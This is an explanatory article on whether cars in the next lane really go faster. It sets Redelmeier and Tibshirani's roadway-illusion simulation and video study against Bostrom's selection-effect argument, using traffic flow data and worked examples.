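# Why cars in the next lane really do go faster: Nick Bostrom's traffic argument and observation selection effects

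## The dispute over the next lane and the terms it uses

Drivers in heavy traffic often complain that the next lane is moving faster. In 1999 Donald Redelmeier, a professor of medicine at the University of Toronto, and Robert Tibshirani, a statistician at Stanford University, argued that this is an illusion that arises even when both lanes have the same average speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in 2000 that the impression is usually correct, because slow lanes hold more cars and therefore more of the drivers making the comparison.

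The disagreement matters for road safety. Redelmeier, who treats people injured in car crashes and studies what causes the crashes, suspected that drivers change lanes more often than they have reason to. According to *The Physics of . . . Changing Lanes* (2005), a magazine article on the dispute, 42,643 people died on American roads in the previous year, including 1,304 (about 3%) in cars that were changing lanes or merging. A driver who takes this risk gains nothing if the next lane only seems faster. But the driver may gain something if it really is faster, and then the advice to stay put needs a better argument.

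Bostrom's interest was mainly philosophical. He was working on a theory of how people should reason when their evidence depends on where they happen to be. Most of his examples came from cosmology and evolutionary biology, but traffic was one that any commuter could check.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a bias that arises because a method of gathering data picks up some cases more readily than others. Bostrom (2001), in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*, explains the idea with a fishing net. Someone who wants to know how big the smallest fish in a pond is catches a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. If the mesh is so wide that smaller fish swim through it, the catch is no evidence about the smallest fish, because it would have looked the same whether the pond held thousands of small fish or none. With a finer mesh that could have held small fish, a catch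 of a hundred fish all longer than a foot would be good evidence that few small ones remain.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, credits the example to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who published it in 1939, before the traffic argument. Bostrom also discusses a postal poll that the magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 US presidential election. The poll predicted a large win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and motor vehicle registries, which left out many poor voters, who strongly favoured Roosevelt but had neither a telephone nor a car during the Depression. A bigger sample would not have helped, and the pollster George Gallup called the election correctly with a sample about a thousandth the size.

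In both cases the fault lies in the instrument, the net or the mailing list. An observation selection effect arises instead because every observation needs an observer placed to make it. Bostrom's standard example is the evolution of intelligent life. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, the one planet people have examined closely. This does not show that such life evolves easily on planets like Earth, because anyone who asks how easily it evolves must come from a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. The observation is equally likely whether intelligent life arises on most Earth-like planets or on very few, as long as it arises somewhere.

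More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Bostrom imagines a telepath who can ask every intelligent species in the universe whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them would say yes, but the telepath would learn nothing about how often intelligent life evolves, because planets where it did not evolve have no one to ask.

The traffic case can involve either an ordinary selection effect or an observational one, depending on who is asking. Suppose a researcher picks drivers at random and asks each whether the next lane is faster. If more drivers are in slow lanes, the researcher will mostly pick drivers from slow lanes. This is an ordinary selection effect, and it comes from the researcher's sampling. Now suppose there is no researcher, only a driver wondering why he is unlucky enough to be in the slow lane again. He can compare the lanes only from where he sits,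 and more drivers sit in the slow lane than in the fast one. Bostrom calls this second effect observational, though in his earlier magazine essay he had applied the term to the random interview as well.

The interview case depends only on where the drivers are in traffic. Treating the lone driver as if someone had picked him at random is a further assumption, and it is more disputable than anything in the interview case.

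### Speed, density and flow

Whether slow lanes hold more drivers depends on how one counts them. Traffic engineers distinguish density from flow, while in everyday speech "a lot of traffic" can mean either. Density is the number of cars on a kilometre of lane at one moment, as shown in a photograph taken from a helicopter. Flow is the number of cars that pass a fixed point in an hour, which a person can count from a bridge.

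The University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationship* gives the equation that connects them:

flow = density × speed

A lane with 50 cars per kilometre, all moving at 20 km/h, therefore has a flow of 50 × 20 = 1,000 cars an hour. NPTEL's *Traffic Stream Characteristics*, a set of engineering course notes, explains why with a short derivation. At 20 km/h a car covers 20 kilometres in an hour, so the cars that pass the bridge during that hour are the ones that were on the 20 kilometres of lane leading up to it when the hour began. Each of those kilometres held 50 cars, which makes 1,000.

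Flow is zero on an empty road and also in a complete standstill, where density is at its highest but nothing moves. It peaks at a density in between, where the road is well used but the cars still move at a reasonable speed. So a person on the bridge who sees few cars go by cannot tell from the count alone whether the lane is nearly empty or nearly blocked.

Speed can also be averaged in two ways, either over all the cars on a stretch of road at one moment or over all the cars that pass a point, as a radar gun does. *Traffic Flow*, a set of course notes from the Mineta Transportation Institute, states that the average over a stretch is never higher than the average at a point. Suppose that at any moment half the cars on a motorway are doing 20 km/h and half are doing 60 km/h, with both kinds spread evenly along it. The average over the stretch is 40 km/h. But the faster cars pass the radar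 gun three times as often as the slower ones, so three quarters of the readings are 60 km/h and one quarter are 20 km/h, which gives an average of 50 km/h.

Both figures are correct. The radar gun oversamples fast cars, much as the wide-meshed net oversamples big fish, while a photograph of the road does not. The equation for flow uses the average over the stretch.

### How the argument arose

Redelmeier and Tibshirani published their account as a short note in *Nature* on 2 September 1999. After simulating congested traffic on a computer and showing driving students a video of a real lane, they concluded that drivers were responding to what they came to call the roadway illusion. Their main explanation was statistical, based on how cars spread out at speed and bunch up when slow. They also suggested psychological factors, for instance that drivers look forwards more than backwards, and that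 being overtaken may be more noticeable than overtaking.

The note drew press attention within weeks. Redelmeier advised drivers to "resist small temptations to change lanes," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lane-Hoppers Alert*. The newspaper also quoted Robert Ervin, who headed the engineering research division of the University of Michigan's Transportation Research Institute. Ervin called the work "a great hypothesis" and wanted experiments that followed real drivers in their own vehicles.

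Bostrom's reply began as an email. On 29 February 2000 Hal Finney, a programmer, posted a long extract from the *Nature* note to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in how technology might change human life. In the post, *Why the other lane always seems faster*, Finney (2000) wrote that he kept a running count in traffic, adding one for each car he passed and subtracting one for each car that passed him. When he did this, the other lane's progress was much less discouraging than his instincts had suggested, and he found that counting helped him stay calm.

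Bostrom (2000), then a postgraduate at the London School of Economics, replied less than twelve hours later under the same subject line, *Why the other lane always seems faster*. He offered an alternative to the illusions: "The other lane *is* faster." He argued that a lane is slow because there are more cars in it, so most observers are in slow lanes and the other lane really is faster most of the time. Finney's count did not surprise him, because every time one car overtakes, another is overtaken, so the pluses and minuses must balance on average. The time spent on each can still differ, and Bostrom thought that drivers spend most of it being overtaken. He acknowledged that the *Nature* note made a related point.

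By June, Bostrom had turned the email into two pages of his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000), under the heading "Traffic planning". The thesis acknowledgements include Finney. Bostrom also fixed a weakness in the email's argument. Roadworks can slow a lane as well as crowding, so the thesis relies only on the correlation that slow lanes tend to be more densely packed, whatever the cause. Bostrom quoted the statistical explanation from *Nature* at length and again called it a related point.

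He then moved to Yale University and wrote up the argument as a separate paper of about a page. The preprint, Bostrom's *Why cars in the next lane do go faster*, is undated, but it cites the thesis, so it cannot be earlier than mid-2000. In it he rejected the safety advice outright, writing that "no case has been made" for telling drivers to change lanes less often. The preprint also lists three of his opponents' psychological factors but omits their explanation about cars spreading out and bunching up, which he had credited to them in both the email and the thesis. The magazine essay and the book omit it too. A reader who knows only these later versions will think that Redelmeier and Tibshirani blamed the whole impression on psychology, and that the two accounts differ more than they do.

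The best-known version is the essay in *Plus*, an online mathematics magazine based at the University of Cambridge. Its date is slightly uncertain, because the web page shows both 1 December 2000 and November 2001. Most of the evidence favours the later date:

- The contents page of Plus Magazine (2001) for November 2001 lists the essay.
- An older copy of Bostrom's essay shows only November 2001.
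- Bostrom's own list, *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, places it in issue 17, from 2001.
- Science News, in *Highway Relativity*, also cites the November 2001 issue.

The December date may not be specific to the essay. The *Puzzle page* of Plus Magazine (2001) for issue 17 shows the same two dates, although that issue had no puzzle. Neither page explains where the earlier date came from.

Bostrom included the argument in *Anthropic Bias*, his 2002 book on observation selection effects, as a section called "SSA in traffic analysis". SSA is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in a suitable group. The section is in a chapter on the rule's uses in science, between evolutionary biology and quantum physics. Much of the wording comes from the preprint, but Bostrom weakened one step. In the preprint, he wrote that the link between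 low speed and dense packing "implies" that the average driver spends a disproportionate share of time in slow lanes. In the book, he wrote that the link "suggests" this but does not logically imply it.

When Redelmeier eventually responded in the press, he conceded Bostrom's point, according to *The Physics of . . . Changing Lanes*, but did not change his advice. He said his own research showed "just how fallible our judgment is", and he thought it better to play safe because changing lanes always carries real risks, even when the benefits are illusory.

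## Simulation and video evidence that drivers misjudge the next lane

Redelmeier and Tibshirani did most of their work by computer simulation because they considered experiments on real drivers unsafe, unethical, impractical or too expensive, and few data existed on how individual cars move in congestion. They simulated two lanes of heavy traffic and compared one car's progress with that of the cars beside it. Their note in *Nature* only summarised this work, and they published a full account in 2000.

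### How the simulation worked

Every simulated car had the same performance, roughly that of a Honda Accord, and the same target speed of 100 km/h. It could reach that speed from a standstill in 10 seconds and stop from it in 5. Each car also had to keep a minimum distance from the car in front, which grew with speed:

minimum distance in metres = (speed in km/h)² ÷ 100 + 1

A car doing 100 km/h therefore needed 101 metres of clear road, while a car doing 20 km/h needed only 5. A car braked if the gap ahead was too short and otherwise accelerated to the target speed.

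The cars started from rest at uneven spacings. About nine gaps in ten were close to 2 metres and the rest were close to 100 metres, for an average of 11.8 metres. In traffic this crowded, almost no car reached its target speed. The cars averaged about 18 km/h, although evenly spaced cars could have travelled at about 31 km/h. Each car crawled for long periods, then sped up briefly when a gap opened in front of it.

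The second lane had the same number of cars and the same average spacing, but the program drew each lane's starting gaps separately. The two lanes therefore had the same average speed, but their jams formed in different places. No car could change lanes.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani ran about 100 simulations for each set of conditions and divided each ten-minute drive into 600 one-second epochs. They counted an epoch as a passing epoch if the driver started it behind one or more cars in the next lane and finished it ahead of them, and as an overtaken epoch if the reverse happened.

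In most epochs, the driver neither passed a car nor was overtaken. A typical drive had about 30% more overtaken epochs than passing epochs (43 versus 33), yet the driver passed about as many cars as overtook him or her, roughly 46 each way. The totals match because a passing epoch contained about 1.4 cars on average and an overtaken epoch about 1.1.

These figures are averages, and individual drives varied. Overtaken epochs outnumbered passing epochs in 70% of the simulations. *The Physics of . . . Changing Lanes* quotes Redelmeier as saying that the imbalance "holds for every driver on the roadway", which is true of a driver's average over many trips but not of every trip.

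Redelmeier and Tibshirani then changed the conditions one at a time. The ratios below are those they reported, so a few differ slightly from ratios calculated from the rounded counts.

| Condition | Overtaken epochs | Passing epochs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 | 33 | 130% |
| Driver tailgates (half the minimum distance) | 33 | 16 | 208% |
| Cars accelerate twice as fast | 41 | 22 | 186% |
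| Starting gaps of exactly 2 or 100 metres | 54 | 36 | 150% |
| Driver holds a steady speed equal to the next lane's average | 48 | 37 | 130% |
| Cars brake twice as fast | 68 | 58 | 117% |
| Starting gaps from a less uneven random pattern | 81 | 70 | 116% |
| Driver compares lanes every two seconds | 16 | 14 | 114% |
| Driver keeps twice the minimum distance | 51 | 46 | 112% |

The size of the imbalance varied a lot, but no setting they tried reversed it. It shrank as traffic thinned and speeds rose. They also said the illusion should not arise on roads where traffic stays orderly and the faster cars keep to the central lanes.

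### Why drivers spend more time being overtaken

Slow cars bunch up and fast ones spread out, so a driver moving quickly past a slow lane passes many cars in a short time. When the driver is in the slow lane, the cars in the next lane are far apart and take longer to go by.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that half the length of each lane moves at 10 km/h with 60 cars per kilometre, and the other half moves at 60 km/h with 10 cars per kilometre. Cars pass through both kinds of stretch at 600 an hour, so the stretches can stay in place without cars piling up between them. Suppose also that the two lanes' patterns are independent.

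A kilometre of slow road takes six minutes and a kilometre of fast road takes one, so a driver spends 6/7 of the time in slow stretches. Wherever the driver is, the next lane has an even chance of being slow or fast at that point. This gives three possibilities:

- The next lane is faster for 3/7 of the time, which is half of the 6/7 that the driver spends in slow stretches.
- The next lane is slower for 1/14 of the time, which is half of the 1/7 that the driver spends in fast stretches.
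- The two lanes move at the same speed for the remaining half of the time.

The next lane is therefore faster for six times as long as it is slower, but the driver loses no ground overall. When the next lane is faster, its cars gain on the driver at 50 km/h and there are 10 of them per kilometre, so 500 an hour overtake the driver. When it is slower, the driver gains on its cars at 50 km/h and there are 60 of them per kilometre, so the driver passes 3,000 an hour. The next lane is faster 3/7 of the time and slower 1/14 of the time, so over a long trip the driver passes about 214 cars an hour and is overtaken by the same number. Both lanes average about 17 km/h.

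In this example, a driver who thinks "the next lane is moving faster than mine right now" will usually be right if the lanes' speeds differ at that moment. The driver would be wrong to conclude that the next lane would be quicker for the whole trip. Bostrom's reply, however, concerns lanes with different average speeds.

Real jams tend to drift backwards along the road, but this does not remove the effect. Treiber and Kesting's textbook *Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2013) sets a problem in which every jam in one lane lies beside a moving stretch of equal length in the other. In the solution, cars stand still in the jams and move at 10 metres per second between them, while the pattern drifts backwards at 5 metres per second. Relative to the pattern, a car moves at 5 metres per second in a jam and 15 outside one, so a jam takes three times as long to get through as a moving stretch. Drivers therefore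 spend 75% of their time in the slower lane whichever lane they choose, and changing lanes does not help.

### Counting moments and counting cars

After the *Nature* note appeared, some people objected that passing a car is instantaneous. Whenever one car passes, another is overtaken at the same instant, so they argued that neither event can take longer than the other. Redelmeier and Tibshirani agreed, but replied that drivers experience and remember traffic as stretches of time spent passing or being overtaken. The illusion arises if drivers compare those stretches instead of counting cars. On this view, the simulation shows what a driver would experience, but explaining the false belief still requires a psychological assumption.

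The size of the imbalance also depends on the length of the interval over which the driver compares lanes. In the example above, if the cars in each stretch are evenly spaced, a driver in a fast stretch passes a slow car every 1.2 seconds. No one-second interval contains more than one car, so there are as many passing intervals as overtaken intervals and the imbalance disappears. With ten-second intervals, each passing interval contains about eight cars and each overtaken interval contains one or two, so overtaken intervals outnumber passing intervals six to one. The simulated cars were more tightly bunched, so several could go by in one second. In the simulation, however, comparing the lanes every two seconds made the imbalance smaller. The baseline figure of 30% therefore depends on how the intervals are counted and does not measure how much faster the next lane seems.

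A driver can avoid the problem by counting cars, as Finney did. Futility Closet's *Road Games* (2021) describes a supporting result by the mathematician Larry Clevenson and colleagues. A driver who passes as many cars as pass him is travelling at the mean speed of the other cars, not the median, as most people would guess. Cars at a given speed go by at a rate equal to their density times the difference between their speed and the driver's. If overtaking cars count as positive and overtaken cars as negative, the total is zero only when the driver's speed equals the mean. A running count near zero is therefore good evidence that the next lane is no faster overall, even if the driver has spent much of the trip watching it move ahead.

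### What drivers expected and what they saw

Redelmeier and Tibshirani asked 110 students on a driving safety course how the time spent passing should compare with the time spent being overtaken if both lanes have the same average speed. Most (74%) said the two should be equal. Only 16% said drivers should spend less time passing, as the simulation supports, and 10% said they should spend more.

Of the students, 46% also said that a difference of more than 10% would make them consider changing lanes, and 72% said that a difference of more than 50% would. The baseline imbalance of 30% falls between these thresholds, so it could plausibly prompt some drivers to move. But people may behave differently in traffic than they say they would on a questionnaire.

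The video test came closer to actual driving. Redelmeier and Tibshirani mounted a camera in a car to film the next lane from the side on a congested road at rush hour. According to *The Physics of . . . Changing Lanes*, a graduate student drove the car and used radio traffic reports to find jams. The researchers then picked four continuous minutes with a lot of passing and overtaking in which the next lane was slightly slower overall.

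They showed this clip to 120 other driving students. 70% said that the next lane was faster, and 65% said they would have moved into it if it was safe. Most (86%) found the clip realistic. If the students had been guessing between faster and slower, about half would have chosen each answer, and a 70% majority among 120 people would have been very unlikely.

The video experiment is the best evidence that people misjudge the next lane. All the viewers saw the same clip, filmed from the faster of the two lanes, so Bostrom's point that most drivers are in the slow lane cannot explain their error.

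But the test used only one clip, which the researchers chose. The responses of 120 viewers give a reasonable estimate of how people judge those four minutes, but little evidence of how they would judge other clips. Redelmeier and Tibshirani reported no comparison clip in which the next lane was faster or the lanes were equal. Without one, it is hard to know whether viewers tend to think the next lane is faster or whether something about this clip misled them. For example, the next lane might have pulled ahead near the end, when viewers were making up their minds.

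The researchers also did not say how much slower the next lane was, or how many passing and overtaken epochs the clip contained. The epoch counts would have helped show whether viewers were responding to the imbalance found in the simulation. The viewers were learners watching a screen, without a driver's view ahead or feel of the car. The result shows that people can get the comparison wrong, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often drivers do.

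### Possible psychological causes

Redelmeier and Tibshirani suggested several psychological causes for this misjudgment. Drivers look forwards, so the cars that have passed them stay in view, and being overtaken is unpleasant. Drivers may also glance at the next lane more often when they are moving slowly and have less to do. Finally, they may read too much into short runs of chance events, so a brief spell of being overtaken can seem long.

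Redelmeier and Tibshirani did not test any of these causes separately. Glancing across more often when moving slowly is itself a selection effect, because drivers then look mostly when the next lane is likely to be faster. If the driver in the example with slow and fast stretches glances across twice as often per minute in slow stretches as in fast ones, the next lane will be faster in twelve glances for every one in which it is slower, up from six.

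The video showed the next lane continuously from the side, so the viewers' error probably had little to do with looking forwards or choosing when to glance across. They may have been misled by the time spent being overtaken, by the greater annoyance of being overtaken or by misreading chance runs, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Later research

Nobody seems to have repeated the video test with a range of clips or tested the illusion on drivers in real traffic. Some later research is relevant to parts of the question.

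In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* (2023), participants watched driving videos and continuously rated the car's speed. They underestimated it on straight roads when the car in front was getting further away, perhaps because they took the growing gap as a sign that their own car was slow. Drivers who judge their speed relative to other cars might also feel slow when cars in the next lane pull ahead, but the study did not compare lanes.

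*A catch-up illusion arising from a distance-dependent perception bias* (2017) reports six experiments in which people judged the relative movement of two runners. They judged it accurately when the runners moved across their field of view, but made errors when the runners moved towards or away from them. Cars in the Toronto clip moved across the view, so this kind of error is unlikely to explain the result. It could still affect drivers who watch the next lane through the windscreen, although judging two runners differs from comparing another car with one's own.

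*Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* (2018) reports that, at two of the sites, the rate of lane changing mostly stayed flat or rose only slightly until the speed difference between lanes reached about 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). This suggests that drivers respond little to small real differences in speed. It does not show why they change lanes when the speeds are nearly equal, and an illusion could cause some of those changes.

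*A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025) describes a computer model in which being passed makes drivers more frustrated. An aggressive driver in the model, who followed other cars more closely, ended up less than 2% faster than a driver who started in the next lane. This is some reason to doubt that impatience makes drivers much faster, but the model can't be evidence that being passed frustrates drivers, because it assumes this.

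### Dawson and Riggs on misjudging average speed

In 2004 the mathematicians Bryan Dawson and Troy Riggs, of Union University in Tennessee, described a different bias in drivers on a flowing highway who estimate the average speed of traffic from the cars they pass and the cars that pass them. In the example reported by Science News, speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 68 mph and a standard deviation of 4 mph, so about two thirds of cars travel between 64 and 72 mph. A driver doing 65 mph will perceive an average of about 70 mph, even if he judges each car's speed correctly.

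The error comes from which cars the driver meets. Cars doing 64 mph and 72 mph are equally common on this highway. But a driver doing 65 mph gains on the slower ones at 1 mph, while the faster ones gain on him at 7 mph, so he meets seven times as many of the faster cars. Weighting every car by the difference between its speed and his gives a perceived average of 70.2 mph.

This bias is like that of the radar gun that picks up too many fast cars, except that the observer is moving. For a driver near the true average speed, it roughly doubles the apparent difference between his speed and the average, so a driver going 1 mph slower than average will seem to be going about 2 mph slower. Dawson said this makes the accelerator and brake feel about twice as sensitive as normal.

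*Worst average encountered highway velocity* (2020) points out that the bias stays finite however fast the driver goes. With Dawson and Riggs's figures, the error peaks at about 2.4 mph, when the driver's speed is 4 to 5 mph from the average, and then shrinks. A driver doing 100 mph would perceive an average of about 67.5 mph, which is nearly right, because he passes almost every car at a similar relative speed and so sees something close to a fair sample.

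The bias Dawson and Riggs describe could add to the roadway illusion for drivers who are slower than average, as Science News suggests, but it has the opposite effect on fast drivers. Someone doing 71 mph on the same highway would perceive an average of about 66 mph, which is too low. The bias therefore cannot explain why drivers in general would think the next lane is faster. The slow driver is also right that traffic is faster than he is, and only exaggerates the difference, from 3 mph to about 5. The calculation assumes that drivers estimate the average by averaging the speeds of the cars they meet, which would need an experiment to confirm.

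## The argument that most drivers are in the slower lane

Bostrom's reply starts from a fact that Redelmeier and Tibshirani also used, that slow cars drive closer together than fast ones. They compared lanes with the same average speed, whereas he had in mind a road where one lane is slower than the other. In the *Plus* essay, Bostrom argues in four steps:

- Slow lanes usually have a higher density than fast lanes.
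- Drivers therefore spend more of their time in slow lanes.
- A driver picked at random at any moment is therefore probably in a slow lane.
- The lane next to that driver is therefore probably faster.

On a two-lane road, the share of drivers who are in the slow lane is

k1 ÷ (k1 + k2)

where k1 is the density of the slow lane and k2 the density of the fast lane. Suppose the slow lane has 50 cars per kilometre at 20 km/h and the fast lane has 25 cars per kilometre at 40 km/h. Then 50 of every 75 drivers, or two thirds, are in the slow lane, and the lane next to them is moving twice as fast as theirs.

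A person counting cars from a bridge would not notice that the slow lane holds more drivers, because 1,000 cars an hour pass in each lane. The slow lane holds more because each driver in it takes three minutes to cover a kilometre, instead of a minute and a half. An interviewer at a toll booth further along would find that half the drivers had come from the slow lane, but a helicopter photograph would show two thirds of the cars in that lane.

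### Counting people and counting time

Erik Bernhardsson explains the same difference with supermarket queues in a blog post, *The lane next to you is more likely to be slower than yours*. One queue takes 10 minutes and the other takes 5, and a shopper who can't tell which is which picks one at random every day for a year. She joins the slow queue on about half her visits but spends two thirds of her waiting time in it, since it accounts for 10 of every 15 minutes. At a random moment in her year of queuing, the other queue is therefore faster with probability 2/3. (The title of the post has this the wrong way round.)

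Bernhardsson offers this as a simpler explanation than cars spreading out at speed, and one that applies to any queue. It works even if people in the slow queue stand no closer together, because they still stay longer. But it assumes that the shopper joins both queues equally often. If she learned to recognise the slow cashier and joined that queue on only one visit in five, she would spend just 10 minutes in it for every 20 in the fast queue. Drivers also choose their lanes, and many prefer the fast one.

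### When the faster lane holds more drivers

In free-flowing traffic, the faster lane can also be the denser one. Suppose a slow lane, perhaps one used by lorries, has 10 cars per kilometre travelling at 80 km/h, and the lane beside it has 16 travelling at 110 km/h. About 62% of drivers are then in the faster lane. The table compares this with the congested example.

| Lane | Density (cars per km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (cars per hour) | Share of drivers at one moment | Share of cars passing a point |
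|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congested, slow | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 67% | 50% |
| Congested, fast | 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 33% | 50% |
| Free-flowing, slow | 10 | 80 | 800 | 38% | 31% |
| Free-flowing, fast | 16 | 110 | 1,760 | 62% | 69% |

Density is flow divided by speed, so the slow lane holds more drivers unless the fast lane's flow is higher by a larger factor than its speed. In the free-flowing example, the fast lane is 1.4 times as fast but carries 2.2 times as many cars an hour, so it holds more drivers.

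This is why Bostrom was right to replace "implies" with "suggests" when he moved the argument from the preprint to his book, in the chapter *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*. His premise is that a lane's speed and its density are negatively correlated. Such a correlation does guarantee something about drivers:

average speed over all drivers = average speed over all lanes + (covariance of speed and density ÷ average density)

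When the covariance is negative, the average speed of drivers is lower than the average speed of lanes. In the congested example, the lanes average 30 km/h and the drivers about 27 km/h.

But Bostrom's conclusion follows only if the correlation holds between neighbouring lanes at the same moment, and it might come mostly from the difference between busy and quiet times. Suppose that at rush hour the free-flowing road in the table has 40 cars per kilometre moving at 30 km/h in one lane and 45 moving at 32 km/h in the other. Across both times of day, density and speed have a strong negative correlation because rush hour is crowded and slow, even though the faster lane holds more drivers at both times.

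### Measured speeds and densities by lane

Traffic measurements confirm that lanes often differ in average speed when a road is not congested. *Measuring Traffic* (2008) gives typical free-flow speeds for American freeways. Where there are two lanes, the speeds are 71.3 mph in the faster lane and 65.8 mph in the slower one. Where there are five, they range from 64.5 to 76.5 mph. *Turning Traffic Monitoring Cameras into Intelligent Sensors for Traffic Density Estimation* (2021) found the highest free-flow speed in the leftmost lane of a road in Sacramento.

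These differences are small, so they produce only a small selection effect. If both lanes of the two-lane freeway had the same flow, about 52% of drivers would be in the slower one. The faster lane would need only 9% more flow than the slower lane to contain most of the drivers.

German data give mixed support to the density premise. On a three-lane stretch of the A3 motorway in April 2000, *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic* found that in free flow the right lane had the lowest speed and flow but the highest density, as Bostrom's argument assumes. However, German drivers must keep right unless they are overtaking, which puts more of them in the slow lane.

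As traffic gets heavier, however, drivers move left. *Two-lane traffic rules for cellular automata* discusses autobahn measurements in which the left lane eventually carries more than half the traffic. If that figure counts cars passing a detector, it does not show which lane holds most of the drivers. If the left lane moves at 120 km/h and the right at 90, for instance, the left must carry more than 57% of the flow to hold most of the drivers. The same measurements suggest that flow breaks down in the left lane first. The usually faster lane may then become the slower, more crowded one, and Bostrom's argument would apply to the drivers in it.

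In *Empirical traffic data and their implications for traffic modeling*, Helbing compared the two lanes of a Dutch motorway, the A9, using data from 1994. The left lane was faster in light traffic and more crowded in heavy traffic. The two lanes reached the same speed only above about 35 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. If the left lane becomes fuller before that point, then at some densities most drivers are in the faster lane. The speeds and densities of the two lanes also rose and fell almost together over the day, so a correlation measured over time would be weak evidence about the difference between them.

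Lorries take up more room than cars, so a lane with many lorries can hold fewer drivers. *Second-order multilane traffic flow models* (2025) uses detector data from the Italian A4 between Trieste and Venice, where heavy vehicles keep to the slow lane. To fit the data, the researchers assumed a maximum density of 50 vehicles per kilometre in the slow lane and 90 in the fast one. If both lanes came to a standstill, only 36% of drivers would be in the slow lane.

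With three lanes, it is less clear what "the next lane" means. According to *Highway traffic data* (2019), which analyses recordings of German motorways, the middle lane usually carries the largest share of vehicles on three-lane roads. If speeds increase from right to left, a driver in the middle has a faster lane on one side and a slower lane on the other. A random driver who looks at a random neighbouring lane will then see a faster one more than half the time only if the right lane holds more drivers than the left. But every driver outside the left lane has a faster lane beside them, so a driver who notices only faster neighbouring lanes will nearly always see one.

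These datasets support Bostrom's conclusion for some roads and traffic conditions, but not as a general rule. None of them records what a random driver would see in the next lane at a random moment.

### How the two accounts fit together

Bostrom's account is closer to his opponents' than his essay suggests. He leaves out their explanation about bunching, but he states as a premise of his own that slower cars "tend to bunch up."

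Redelmeier and Tibshirani applied the fact that slower traffic is denser to stretches of road within each lane, while Bostrom applied it mainly to whole lanes. He also mentions "a section of a lane", and if the sections are short, his argument becomes much the same as theirs.

The remaining disagreement is about the facts of traffic. According to Science News, Bostrom thinks adjacent lanes do not typically have the same average speed. The American lane speeds support him for light traffic, but the Dutch data favour Redelmeier and Tibshirani for heavy traffic, which is what they set out to study. Cars in their simulation were 11.8 metres apart on average. That is about 85 cars per kilometre, well above the density at which the two Dutch lanes reached the same speed.

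The belief that Redelmeier and Tibshirani called an illusion was also about the whole trip, not the present moment. Bostrom's argument supports that belief only where one lane stays slower and holds more drivers.

### Whether changing lanes saves time

Bostrom argues that changing lanes can be worthwhile even when both lanes have the same average speed. In the preprint, he says that a driver in a hurry cares about speed over the next couple of miles, and that over that distance the next lane is faster more often than not. He adds that drivers must weigh the gain against the effort and risk.

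In an ideal case, the gain from changing lanes could be large. In the pattern of alternating jams from Treiber and Kesting's textbook, cars stand still three quarters of the time and move at 10 metres per second for the rest. A driver who stays in either lane therefore averages 2.5 metres per second. Changing lanes only once gains nothing, but a driver who changed at the start of every jam could keep moving at 10 metres per second, four times the average.

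This driver would need to know where each jam began and find a gap every time. Real drivers see only a short way ahead, and the video test suggests that they can misjudge which lane is faster. Redelmeier and Tibshirani's simulation does not show how much drivers would gain by switching, because none of its cars could change lanes. The two researchers accepted that a driver in congestion can sometimes gain by changing lanes, but thought the gains were smaller than people usually believe.

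### Whether more lane changes would help traffic

Bostrom also compares lane changing to diffusion in a gas. He argues that if more drivers switch, the lanes reach equal speeds sooner and the road carries more vehicles, "at least in the ideal case".

Evening out the lanes can raise flow, depending on how speed falls as density rises. Suppose cars travel at 100 km/h in an empty lane and slow by 1 km/h for each additional car per kilometre. A lane with 80 cars per kilometre then moves at 20 km/h, and one with 40 moves at 60 km/h. Together they carry 1,600 + 2,400 = 4,000 cars an hour. If each lane has 60 cars per kilometre instead, both move at 40 km/h and together carry 4,800 cars an hour, which is 20% more.

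Under other assumptions, evening out the lanes does not increase flow. *A kinematic wave theory of lane-changing traffic flow* (Jin, 2018) uses a common model in which flow falls in a straight line as density rises once a lane is congested. With Jin's figures, two lanes with 160 and 80 cars per mile carry a total of 3,120 cars an hour, the same as two lanes with 120 each. This is because each car that changes lanes adds as much flow to the lane it leaves as it takes from the lane it joins.

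In a computer test in *Second-order multilane traffic flow models*, lane changes only partly even out the two lanes. At the start, 150 cars stand still in one lane of a 1,500-metre ring road while 30 move freely in the other. Once cars can change lanes, the numbers settle at 99 and 81, and the total flow, calculated from the speeds and densities, rises to about two and a half times its starting value. The second lane still moves about twice as fast as the first, but no more cars can enter it because its cars are about 18.5 metres apart and the model requires a gap of 20 metres.

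In another test with three lanes, allowing lane changes weakened the stop-and-go waves and raised flow in every lane. This supports Bostrom's idea, but lane changes in the model are instantaneous, so it leaves out part of the disruption that real ones cause.

Jin estimated that disruption by counting a car in both lanes while it moves between them. If cars spend a tenth of their travel time changing lanes, they take up as much road as 10% more cars would, and the road's capacity falls by about 9%. Using 75 minutes of vehicle tracks from Interstate 80 in California, he calculated a loss of 8% to 18%, depending on how far sideways a car must move to complete a lane change. The loss follows largely from the decision to count cars twice, and the site was next to an on-ramp, where many drivers had to change lanes. Jin also thought lane changes could help in sparse traffic by balancing the lanes.

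The best evidence on optional lane changes comes from *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact of a single discretionary lane change* (Hou, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 228 of them on Japanese expressways. Each change affected five or six following cars in each lane for roughly 25 seconds. On average, the cars behind in the new lane lost 10.8 metres in total, while those behind in the old lane gained 4.7 metres. The net loss of 6.1 metres is not statistically distinguishable from zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.9 metres to a gain of 9.8.

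These figures leave out any time saved by the driver who moved, so they do not show that an optional lane change slows traffic overall. Hou and colleagues also excluded cases where other drivers changed lanes nearby at about the same time. Their results therefore cannot show what would happen if everyone switched more often, as Bostrom proposed.

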